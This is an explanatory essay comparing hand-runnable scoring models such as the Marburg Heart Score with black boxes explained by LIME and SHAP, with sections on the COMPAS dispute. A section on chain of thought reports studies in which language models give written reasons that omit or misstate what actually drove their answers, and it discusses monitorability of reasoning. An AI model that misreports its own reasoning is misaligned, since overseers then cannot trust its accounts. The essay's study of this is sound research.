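# Predictive models built from steps a person can carry out, compared with explained black boxes

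## Models that a person can run by hand

A predictive model is a procedure that uses recorded facts about a case to estimate something not yet known about it, such as whether a patient has heart disease or what mark an examiner would give a student's answer. Computers run most predictive models today, and many of these models involve far more arithmetic than anyone could follow. A model is called a black box if it is too complex to follow or if its owner keeps its workings secret. Other models are small enough to run by hand. A human-executable model is a chain of stated steps, such as checking a fact, adding a point or comparing a total with a limit. A person could carry out each step, and the results together determine the prediction. Researchers often explain a black box with a second method applied after training. Advocates of human-executable models argue that these models don't need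 one because their steps sufficiently explain the prediction.

### Five questions about chest pain

Family doctors see many patients with chest pain, and in most of them the heart is not the cause. The Marburg Heart Score, which German researchers published in 2010, helps a doctor pick out, without test results, the patients who probably do not have coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the vessels that feed the heart muscle. *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage* (Manten, Melessen and colleagues, 2026) lists the score's five items, each worth zero or one point. The table applies them to an invented patient, a 58-year-old man whose chest hurts when he climbs stairs and who thinks he has pulled a muscle.

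| Question | Answer that earns a point | This patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient a man of 55 or over, or a woman of 65 or over? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Does the patient have known disease of the arteries of the heart, brain or limbs? | Yes | No | 0 |
| Does exercise make the pain worse? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Does pressing on the chest reproduce the pain? | No | No | 1 |
| Does the patient think the pain comes from the heart? | Yes | No | 0 |
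| Total | | | 3 |

The fourth question is scored in reverse, unlike the others. Patients get the point if a doctor cannot bring on the pain by pressing on the chest, because pain that pressing brings on more likely comes from the chest wall.

Each recorded property that a model uses, such as "exercise makes the pain worse", is a feature. A model that adds points for the features present and compares the total with a threshold is a scoring system. Hanselle, Heid and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning*, define one by three ingredients: a set of yes/no features, a whole number of points for each, and the threshold. Write x for the value of a feature (1 if it holds, 0 if not), s for its points and t for the threshold. A system with five features then gives a positive prediction when

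s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃ + s₄x₄ + s₅x₅ ≥ t

In the Marburg score every s is 1, and in general practice t is 3. The man on the stairs has 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3 points, which reaches the threshold, so his doctor would consider further tests. In the studies that checked the score on new patients, about 17 per cent of people with three points had coronary disease, so he probably does not have it. The figure was under 2.5 per cent for people with two points or less and about half for those with four or five. If pressing on the man's chest had hurt, he would have scored two, which is below the threshold. A woman of 58 with his other four answers would also have scored two.

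The developers chose a threshold of three because it best separated patients with coronary disease from those without. Among 672 Swiss patients whose records were not used to build the score, this threshold identified 87 per cent of those with the disease and correctly ruled it out in 81 per cent of those without. A threshold of two identified almost everyone with the disease but sent many more healthy people for tests. Choosing between the two thresholds requires a medical judgement about which error matters more.

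The best threshold also depends on who is using the score and on whom. When Manten and colleagues tried the score in telephone triage at a Dutch out-of-hours practice, they found no established cut-off for that use, so they compared several. Two points or more gave the best balance. That cut-off flagged 74 per cent of callers and caught 32 of the 36 who went on to have a major event, such as a heart attack or another urgent condition, but only 28 per cent of the others scored below it. These figures are rough, because the researchers had complete answers for just 280 of 1,254 eligible callers, and those 280 looked sicker than the rest. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of the Marburg Heart Score to Triage Patients*, nurses at four French hospitals scored 1,045 emergency patients and counted two points or fewer as low risk. The area under the curve was 0.603, compared with 0.90 for the Swiss patients.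 This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The Dutch and French teams were looking for acute emergencies, though, while the score's makers had looked mostly for slow narrowing of the arteries in people visiting a doctor's surgery.

In *Stellungnahme zur kritischen Bewertung der Nationalen VersorgungsLeitlinie zur chronischen koronaren Herzerkrankung*, Mehilli, Eckardt and colleagues (2025) explain why three medical societies refused to endorse a German national guideline that recommends the score. They call the score inaccurate and say that German doctors do not routinely use it. They object that it leaves out diabetes, high blood pressure and smoking, and they prefer larger models that include such risk factors and have been validated on more than 50,000 people.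 They also cite a meta-analysis in which the score did no better than the family doctor's own judgement, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the meta-analysis concerned acute events. The missing risk factors are a stronger objection. Mehilli and colleagues also write, wrongly, that women enter the score only from the age of 55. Women get the point for age from 65, and a younger woman can still get the other four points. A reader can check both the objection and the mistake against the score's five lines of text, without access to anyone's data or software. Being able to run a model by hand lets people argue about it in public, though it doesn't make the model accurate.

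### Scores older than the computer

Doctors and officials used scores of this kind long before opaque software became a concern. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men released on parole from Illinois prisons. He took 21 factors, among them the type of offence and the man's work record, and gave each man a point for every factor on which he belonged to a group that violated parole less often than average. The violation rate was 1.5 per cent among men with 16 or more points and 76 per cent among those with two to four. Burgess computed these rates on the same men he had used to derive the factors, so they overstate how well his method predicts. One factor was "social type", with labels such as "ne'er-do-well" and "farm boy", which a clerk could tick without being able to say what would make them incorrect.

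Virginia Apgar, an anaesthetist in New York, published a score for newborn babies in 1953. One minute after the birth, someone checks five signs (heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour) and gives each zero, one or two points. The score was useful because someone in a delivery room could finish it in seconds and a colleague could repeat it. Like the Marburg score, it gives every sign the same maximum, although a baby's colour is unlikely to matter exactly as much as its heart rate.

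*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, published by the psychologist Robyn Dawes in 1979, examines why such crude weighting works. Dawes called a weighted sum improper if its weights had not been fitted to the data, for instance if every factor was put on a common scale and weighted equally. In a handful of prediction problems, including the later success of graduate students, such sums predicted better than trained judges who had the same information. Dawes still saw value in expertise, because experts were good at knowing which factors to look at and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. They were bad at combining the factors in their heads, which is the step the sum replaces.

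The Marburg researchers found something similar. They used statistical analysis to find ten features that each helped predict coronary disease, then removed five and gave the rest one point each. The final score predicted almost as well as 24 more complicated versions, with an area under the curve of 0.87 against 0.87 to 0.89. However, Dawes compared his sums with human judges, not with modern machine learning, so his result doesn't show that a short score will match a large model. Hanselle and colleagues note that domain experts often made scoring systems by hand in the past, whereas newer methods learn the features and points from data and are designed to balance simplicity against the quality of the recommendations.

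### Three meanings of transparency

The Marburg score seems transparent, but the word has several meanings. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished three notions of transparency.

The strictest is simulatability, a property of the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the data for a case and the model's parameters (the numbers fixed in training, such as the points) and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton conceded that "reasonable" is a matter of opinion, but thought that the limits of the human mind restrict how much people can disagree about it. He also distinguished a model's total size from the number of steps needed for one prediction. A decision tree, for example, is a branching sequence of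 questions in which each answer determines the next question. A tree with twenty yes/no questions along every path can have more than a million end points, too many for anyone to take in, but a nurse could run it for one patient in a few minutes because that patient passes through only twenty questions.

A model is decomposable if a person can understand what each input, parameter and calculation means. Lipton's example is a node in a decision tree that stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs do not qualify, even if their arithmetic is simple. Lipton also cautioned that some parameters only look meaningful. In a linear model, which is a weighted sum, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so it is misleading to read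 that weight as a plain fact about vaccines.

The third notion, algorithmic transparency, is about how the model is trained. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that no such guarantee existed for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He also wrote that humans are not transparent in any of the three senses.

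A person can easily simulate the Marburg score by answering five questions and doing a short sum, and each part of the score has a plain meaning. The process of building it was less tidy. The researchers fitted a standard regression and then pruned it by hand, taking care not to lose much accuracy or miss many more sick patients. Doctors can use the score without knowing this, but anyone who wants to build a new one for another country needs to know it.

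Lipton used these distinctions to argue, against a common assumption, that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person tries in order, and one with thousands of entries is no easier to understand than the model it replaces. An unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network, a model that passes numbers through layers of weighted sums. So the designer of a human-executable model has to consider the number of steps and what each one requires of the person carrying it out, as well as the model's format.

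### Four principles for a chain of steps

In *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) at Stanford have since turned that concern into a standard for software that marks students' short written answers. They were dissatisfied with the results of a 2023 competition for marking mathematics answers, run by a US government statistics agency, in which several entries came close to human accuracy but none met the organisers' criteria for interpretability. They based the standard's four principles on what students, test designers and the people who rely on test results each need from an explanation. A student may want to contest a mark, for example, while a designer wants to know which part of the model to repair.

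The first principle is that an explanation must faithfully describe the computation that produced the score. "One point for age, one for exertion, one for the absence of tenderness, and three reaches the threshold" does this for the Marburg calculation. When someone asks a language model to justify a mark, the reasons it writes may have little to do with how it produced the mark.

The model must also be grounded, meaning it starts from features that a person can understand and find in the student's work. One of the test questions is how pandas and koalas are alike and how both differ from pythons. A grounded feature would be "the answer states that pandas and koalas each eat mainly one plant", while a similarity score computed from a language model's internal representations of two texts would not be grounded.

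The third requirement is that a model be traceable, which means that the scoring that follows from the features must break down into subroutines, each doing one well-defined piece of reasoning on stated inputs. For example, looking for the statement about diet, looking up its points and adding them to the total would be three subroutines. A chart of which words mattered most to a finished score doesn't meet the requirement because it contains no such steps.

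Last, the steps must be interchangeable, meaning that a person can do any one of them in the model's place and the rest of the model will continue from that person's result. For example, if the software misses the statement about diet, a teacher can correct that one label and recalculate the mark.

Kim and colleagues combine the last two principles by requiring that the reasoning be "decomposable into clear, sequential steps that a human could reliably execute and possibly intervene".

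Traceability and interchangeability overlap with Lipton's decomposability but require more. Every part of a weighted sum of 500 readable features has a meaning, but the list of weights does not by itself give a person a task to carry out. Traceability adds an order of steps, each with a stated task and an output that someone can read before the next step begins. Interchangeability adds that a person may do the task at a step and that the prediction then uses the person's answer. Suppose a second doctor examines the 58-year-old man, presses more firmly and finds the sore spot. She changes one answer, the total drops from three to two, and the prediction changes, while the other four answers and the threshold stay the same. Replacing the output of one step and recomputing the prediction is an intervention.

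Discussing new European rules under which people could contest automated decisions, Lipton wrote that a useful explanation would have to make claims that could be shown to be false and offer a way to change the decision if they were. None of his three kinds of transparency guarantees such a way. The interchangeable step does, if whoever runs the model lets people use it.

The Stanford standard is looser than Lipton's in one respect. Lipton wanted every calculation to make sense to a person. Kim and colleagues allow some intermediate quantities to remain unintelligible as long as the steps together account for the whole of the scoring. In AnalyticScore, which they built to demonstrate the principles, a language model does the labelling. A person must be able to do the same task, but need not do it by the same computation. The work can be divided between the person and the model at almost any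 point. INTERCHEST, a close relative of the Marburg score, has an item for the doctor's suspicion that something serious is wrong. When Manten and colleagues adapted it for the telephone, the triage assistant rated her own sense of alarm from 1 to 10, and a rating of 5.5 or more added a point. A person did that step from the start, and the sum that follows it is still traceable.

Much then depends on how well the task is defined. When researchers checked the Marburg score on Swiss patients, they had no data on whether the patients thought their pain came from the heart, so they used whether the patients were very worried about it instead. A patient might well answer those two questions differently. In the Dutch study, researchers coded a symptom as absent unless the record explicitly mentioned it. Applied to the palpation item, where absence earns the point, that convention would give a point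 to a caller whose answer nobody had written down. Neither choice was unreasonable, but two people who follow the same five lines can reach different totals if one of them does not know about such conventions, which the score's written steps do not mention.

A person can carry out a step without knowing why it is there. A doctor can check whether exertion makes a patient's pain worse, but she cannot learn from examining the patient that this should count for one point rather than two, because that number came from other people's records. The distinction matters for the conclusion that advocates draw. Kim and colleagues write that showing the features and the exact decision process reveals the mechanism the model actually used. The stronger claim, which needs examining, is that a model broken into such steps needs no further explanation, because the steps are the explanation and anyone who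 doubts the prediction can go through them, find the one that looks wrong and redo it.

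## How such models differ from an explained black box

Most people who want a prediction explained have a black box that already predicts well, rather than a model like the Marburg score. They apply a second method to find out why the black box made a particular prediction, and researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, both produce a short list of features with a number beside each. This list looks much like a scoring system but isn't one, as a model with only two features can show.

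### One rule, explained twice

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses an invented model that estimates the risk of a disease from two symptoms, fever and cough. The risk is 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Equal numbers of patients have both symptoms, only a fever, only a cough, and neither, so the average risk is 20. A person could run this model in a few seconds. But suppose it is part of a large neural network, and a doctor can only enter a patient's symptoms and read the result. Her patient has both symptoms, and the result is 80.

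Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's outputs near one case. The method makes altered copies of the case by removing some of its features, runs the black box on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies that are closer to the original. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to the results. If f is the black box and g the simple model, LIME looks for the g that minimises

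Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the copies. For each copy, z is the input to the black box, z′ is the same copy written as a list of yes/no features, and πₓ(z) is its weight, which shrinks with distance from the original case x. Ω(g) is a penalty on complicated explanations, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of features.

Two symptoms give only four combinations to run. Suppose the patient's own combination has a weight of 1, the two with one symptom removed have ½ each, and the one with both removed has ¼. The best-fitting sum then starts at −35.6 and adds 53.3 for a fever and 53.3 for a cough. It gives 71 for this patient, whose actual result was 80, and 18 for someone with only a fever, whose actual result would be 0. With equal weights on all four combinations, each symptom adds 40 instead. Both sums correctly show that each symptom raises this patient's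 risk, but neither shows that a fever without a cough adds nothing. The user has to choose how fast the weights shrink, and with more features LIME samples altered copies of the patient at random, so two runs can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting these explanations.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the average prediction and divides the difference between that and the patient's own prediction among the features. Imagine revealing the patient's features one at a time. Each feature gets the change in the expected prediction at the moment someone reveals it. Since that change can depend on the order, SHAP averages over every possible order:

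φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the amount assigned to feature i, M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the average prediction once the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

For the patient with both symptoms, the expected risk starts at 20. If the fever comes first, the risk rises to 40, because half of the patients with a fever also have a cough, and the cough then raises it to 80. So the fever gets 20 and the cough 40. In the other order the amounts swap, so each symptom averages 30. The starting point and the two averages add up to the predicted risk (20 + 30 + 30 = 80), a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that only one way of sharing out the credit has this property, gives nothing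 to missing features, and never lowers a feature's share when a change to the model increases that feature's effect. The equal split also seems natural to people. It was the most common answer when Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 online participants to divide the 60 points.

The same calculation for all four kinds of patient gives this table.

| Patient | Average risk | Fever | Cough | Model's output |
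|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 20 | +30 | +30 | 80 |
| Fever only | 20 | +10 | −30 | 0 |
| Cough only | 20 | −30 | +10 | 0 |
| Neither | 20 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

Every row adds up correctly. But a doctor who has seen only the first row, and whose next patient has a fever and no cough, might reasonably calculate 20 + 30 = 50, when the right answer is 0. Fever adds 30 for the first patient but 10 for the second, whereas the age criterion in the Marburg score adds one point for every patient who meets it.

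Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) explain the discrepancy in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. SHAP gives no separate amount to an interaction, meaning an effect that two features have only in combination, so it includes the interaction in the features' individual amounts. Adding a term for the pair fixes the toy example. The first patient then has +20 for the fever, +20 for the cough and +20 for the pair, the second has +20, −20 and −20, and the fever's amount is the same for both. Larger models may need far more terms. Bordt and von Luxburg trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict income, and it relied on interactions among many features at once. Even ten features have 1,023 possible combinations.

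In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods, including SHAP, that assign each input an amount so that the amounts always add up to the prediction, and that explain the sum of two models by adding their explanations. They prove that, for reasonably flexible models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at telling a user how the model will behave. They add that once the user has a definite question, running the model again several times can work better. For example, the doctor who wants to know what the model would output if the cough cleared up can enter the patient without the cough and read off 0.

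### Whether an explanation has to be wrong

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation reproduced everything the black box computes, nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation is inaccurate somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a person given an explanation for one case can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. Rudin concludes that people who make high-stakes decisions should instead use models they can follow.

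The inventors of these methods accept much of the premise. Ribeiro and colleagues say that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model, and Lundberg and Lee say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. He measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes the same outputs, so even a huge network counts as simple if a one-line program such as "80 if fever and cough, otherwise 0" can replace it.

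Rao also proves that an explanation of one region of cases can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole model and still be accurate in that region. Rudin's argument depends on defining an explanation as a second model that stands in for most of the first. It doesn't apply to a statement like "Your risk came out at 80, and without the cough it would have been 0." That statement is exactly true of the toy model, but it covers only two cases and could not replace the model.

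A partial explanation of a black box can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts in a Christian newsgroup from posts in an atheist one, and it was right on 94 per cent of the posts held back from training. For one post, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the words that mattered to the prediction. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those came from the atheist group. This was enough to show that the classifier had learned the wrong thing, even without a complete account of how it worked. Showing that a calculation was right takes much more, because every step has to be sound.

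Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, the common version of SHAP recovers those terms, even when the features are correlated. For example, if 40 per cent of patients get the point for age in the Marburg total, SHAP gives +0.6 to those who have the point and −0.4 to those who don't. The difference is the one point in the published score. A reader who saw the SHAP values for enough patients could rebuild the table. Rudin could reply that the owner of a model that SHAP can explain this well could have printed the model instead. The recovery also applies only to the total. If the doctor uses SHAP to explain the final recommendation, which is positive at three points or more, interactions between features matter again, because the point for age changes that recommendation only for a patient with exactly two other points.

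A further problem is that two models can give nearly the same answers for different reasons. Rudin considers overlooking this the more important misconception, and her example is a dispute over race in American courts.

### What outsiders could learn about COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), kept the formula secret. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how journalists obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and fitted a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, to 6,172 of them. The regression predicted whether a defendant would get a medium or high score, using race, age, sex, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether police arrested the person again within two years. It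 estimated that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants who were alike in the other respects.

Under the regression's published coefficients, a man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences, a felony charge and no new arrest has a 17.9 per cent probability of scoring high if he is white and a 25.9 per cent probability if he is black. The second probability is 45 per cent larger than the first. The relative gap is smaller for defendants who were already likely to score high.

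Rudin argues that a regression that mimics COMPAS does not show that COMPAS uses race. Race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so if the regression handles age badly, some of the effect of age can appear in the coefficient for race. Northpointe's published outline of the violent crime score includes age, age at first arrest and three groups of questionnaire items, but no term for race.

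Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out the real formula behind COMPAS. They reasoned that the lowest score at each age should belong to people with nothing else raising their score, so the lower edge of a plot of scores against age should trace the part of the formula that depends on age. The edge they found was bent, not straight as Northpointe's guide for practitioners implied. The general score fell by 0.056 for each year of age up to 33, but by only 0.021 a year after 50. They then subtracted this curve and found that adding race barely helped a random forest predict what remained, lowering its typical error from 0.533 to 0.524. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

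The hypothesis deserves as much suspicion as the claim it opposes, because Rudin and colleagues say they cannot verify their result. They had none of the twelve questionnaire items on work and education and none of the ten on drugs, and they suspected that both sets of items were closely related to race. They also fault ProPublica's journalists for assuming that age has a linear effect, but ProPublica's table enters age in three bands. A weaker criticism still holds, because a man of 26 and a man of 44 fall in the same band, and black defendants in the county tended to be younger.

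Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered, "It is an equation!" in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. The two sides also disagreed about the number of inputs. Critics had cited the 137 variables that the questionnaire collects, but equivant says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these play no part in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the score for violent crime uses at most 26. Northpointe says the agencies that use COMPAS can see its full logic, but defendants and journalists cannot.

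*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) uses outputs to study COMPAS, a secret model, more carefully than by fitting a single model to them. It considers every model in a large class that predicts the COMPAS violence score well enough, and finds the least and the most that any of them relies on race. This range holds for COMPAS only if the class contains models close enough to it. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) calls the journalists' conclusion unwarranted because accurate models need not use race. But the models it tests predict new offences, not the COMPAS score, so they show little about what COMPAS itself uses.

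Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. As a summary, the regression is fairly accurate, since black defendants in Broward County did get higher scores than white defendants with similar records. ProPublica's claim in its main article that it had "isolated the effect of race" goes too far. Its best-known finding comes from simple counts and doesn't depend on the regression. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants.

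### Reasons that a language model writes down

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, often before it gives the answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and it resembles the sequence of readable steps that Kim and colleagues ask for. The resemblance is closer when the model writes the text before the answer, because it then takes the text as input when it continues. That makes the text part of the computation, though possibly a small part, whereas an explanation written after the answer is another post-hoc explanation.

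*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers, using two models that are now obsolete, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, the models saw worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A, and they then chose A more often on new questions. In another, the user's question suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The written reasoning made a plausible case for whichever answer the model gave. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the source of the bias.

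Those tests relied on planted cues. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used none in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, and separately asked the same question with the two things swapped. A model that answers yes both times, with a tidy argument each time, cannot have reached both answers by reasoning from the same facts. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in this way on 13 per cent of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 0.04 per cent when it reasoned at length before answering. The second figure is encouraging, but the test catches only unfaithful reasoning that leads to a contradiction. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models leave out what influenced their answers. They put hints in questions and examined the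 cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about a quarter of these.

Safety researchers often settle for a weaker property, monitorability, meaning that someone reading the reasoning can tell whether the model is doing something it shouldn't. A reader may still spot an attempt to cheat even if the reasoning has gaps. Newer models aren't necessarily easier to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, reported reduced monitorability.

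A more direct test of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to change a line of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Lanham and colleagues (2023), also at Anthropic, did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by inserting mistakes and cutting the text short. The answer depended heavily on the text in some tasks and very little in others. In AnalyticScore, the Stanford marking system, a separate calculation turns the language model's labels into a mark, so changing a label always has its stated effect. How the language model arrived at a label remains obscure, but the teacher can check the label against the student's answer, which is much less work than checking an essay of reasons for the mark.

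### Steps found inside a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what each part of a trained network computes by examining the network's internal numbers. LIME and SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they cannot distinguish two models that compute the same answers in different ways. A method that examines the internal numbers might be able to, and could then find steps in a network that nobody designed to work in steps.

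To meet Kim and colleagues' standard, the steps would have to be simple enough for a person to carry out using features of the case, and together they would have to leave no large part of the network's answer unexplained. Changing one step would have to change the answer as the explanation predicts. All of this must hold for new cases as well as the one the researchers studied, because a patient or student who contests a decision brings a new case.

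In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic meet parts of this standard for particular prompts. They built a more readable substitute for some of the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to trace how the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity that stood for Texas, and then activity that led to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas activity with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They had intervened on an intermediate step in the computation, which a person could also carry out by naming the state that Dallas is in.

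The same team asked the model to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model gave the school method of carrying the one. That method is a correct way to add the numbers, but it did not describe the calculation that the researchers found.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), reports that the readable substitute chose the same next word as the original model only about half the time. To explain a particular prompt, the researchers add the difference between the two models back as error terms that nobody can interpret. A scoring system would not count as traceable if it had a term labelled "other" that was set separately for each patient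 to make the total come out right.

To make a model's steps easier to find, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models with nearly all their connections forced to zero, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in a computer program with the right kind of quotation mark, they could isolate a small group of connected parts that still did the task when they disabled the rest. These groups were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary models that performed equally well. The method lies somewhere between discovering a model's steps and designing them, because the training imposes simplicity without specifying what any step should be. But the tasks are very small, and such networks need far more computing power to train to the same level of ability. No one has yet used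 these methods to give a student the full set of steps behind a mark.

### Reasons to keep the black box

None of this shows that a person should prefer the simpler model. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) argue for keeping the most accurate model and explaining it well. In their tests, models that add up many small decision trees predicted death within twenty years, the progress of kidney disease and the length of hospital procedures more accurately than linear models or neural networks did. The team also found a way to compute SHAP values for such models exactly and quickly, which removes the noise from random sampling. However, exact values still behave like those in the fever table.

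They also argue that a simple model can itself mislead. They took real patients' ages and body mass indexes, invented an outcome that depended only on those two features, and made the effect of body mass index more and more curved. A linear model could not represent the curve, so it began to give weight to features unrelated to the outcome, even when it still predicted as well as the trees did. A reader could follow that model's whole calculation and still learn something false about health. The example doesn't count against every human-executable model, because a scoring system could roughly follow a curve by giving points for bands of body mass index. But it does limit the claim that a model's steps are the explanation, since steps that explain a prediction may not describe the disease.

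The philosopher Maya Krishnan challenges the demand for interpretability in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Like Lipton, she argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, but she draws a different conclusion. She argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of another goal, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. She thinks they should ask directly how to achieve that goal, and that the answer often won't involve understanding the algorithm. In her view, researchers overlook other solutions when they treat interpretability as the problem to solve.

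The COMPAS dispute largely supports her. The figures of 45 and 23 per cent came from comparing scores with later arrests, and they would be just as troubling if COMPAS were a published table of points. Much of what an individual needs can also come from outside the model. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole, found a mistake on his COMPAS form but could not show that it had affected his score. To find out whether it had, he needed someone to correct the form and run COMPAS again, which doesn't require understanding the formula.

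Rerunning a model helps only people who already know what to change, though. Neither the general nor the violent COMPAS score includes the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes the score already covers a brutal kidnapping won't add anything for it, and one who assumes it doesn't has no scale for deciding how much to add. With a table of points, either judge could see that the charge was missing and compare its seriousness with the listed items.

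## Turning a case into features a person can check

A table of points is useful only once someone has established which features a case has. For the Marburg score, a doctor does this by asking a few questions and pressing on the patient's chest. A student's written answer comes with no ready-made list of features to check, so someone has to decide what to look for in answers to that exam question, and then look for it in each one. AnalyticScore, the marking system from Stanford, uses language models for both steps. A separate calculation then adds up the weights of the features they found and compares the total with thresholds to get the mark.

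### Fifteen statements from a thousand answers

Kim and colleagues tested the system on a public collection of answers by American schoolchildren to ten science and reading questions. The answers are a few sentences long, and human examiners had marked them all. For each question, the researchers gave GPT-4.1, a large language model from OpenAI, a thousand student answers. They asked it for 15 short statements that many students had made and that distinguished their answers from the others. For the question about pandas, koalas and pythons, one statement was "Pythons are generalists", meaning they can live in many habitats and eat many foods. Another question has two parts, a character trait and the evidence for it, so the researchers collected 15 statements for each part.

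GPT-4.1 does not have the examiners' marks at this stage, so the statements describe what students tend to write, and some may be common mistakes. These can be useful, because a mistake can count against a student in the final sum. But the list may omit a correct idea that few students had, and no later step can then give credit for it. Kim and colleagues suggest that test designers review and edit the list, much as they already read trial answers to improve a marking guide. The researchers did not know what the designers of these ten questions had wanted to test, so they could not check whether the statements covered it.

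The instructions also require statements to be "atomic and isolated", so GPT-4.1 must list A and B separately instead of writing "A, because B". The limit is 15 statements because each one adds work for the people who might have to take over the task.

### One answer, one statement, three labels

In a second prompt, a language model gets the exam question, one student's answer and one statement, and picks one of three labels. The answer gets a 2 if it directly paraphrases the statement in clearly synonymous wording, and a 1 if it paraphrases the main parts but not the whole. Otherwise it gets a 0, even if it seems to imply the statement. For example, one student in the collection ended an answer with "Pythons are the generalists", which is a clear 2 for a statement that pythons are generalists. A student who wrote that pythons can live almost anywhere might get a 0, because that only implies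 the statement. The label doesn't depend on whether the student is right, so an answer that repeats a common mistake word for word gets a 2 for the statement describing that mistake.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different labels. AnalyticScore therefore repeats the prompt until one label has come up three times, which takes three to seven runs. This removes some of the random variation, but it doesn't help if the model regularly mislabels a certain kind of answer, because the wrong label will then reach three first.

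The prompt also asks the model to write up to 100 words of explanation before it gives the label, since models often answer better after writing out their reasons. AnalyticScore discards this explanation, and recent evidence supports that decision. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models by deleting one sentence at a time from their written reasoning. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18 per cent of these deletions changed the answer on tasks that involved arithmetic or judging the tone of a text. The test may understate how much the reasoning matters, because deleting a sentence that matters may not change the answer if its neighbours make the same point. Even so, the result is a good reason not to show a teacher the explanation as the cause of a label.

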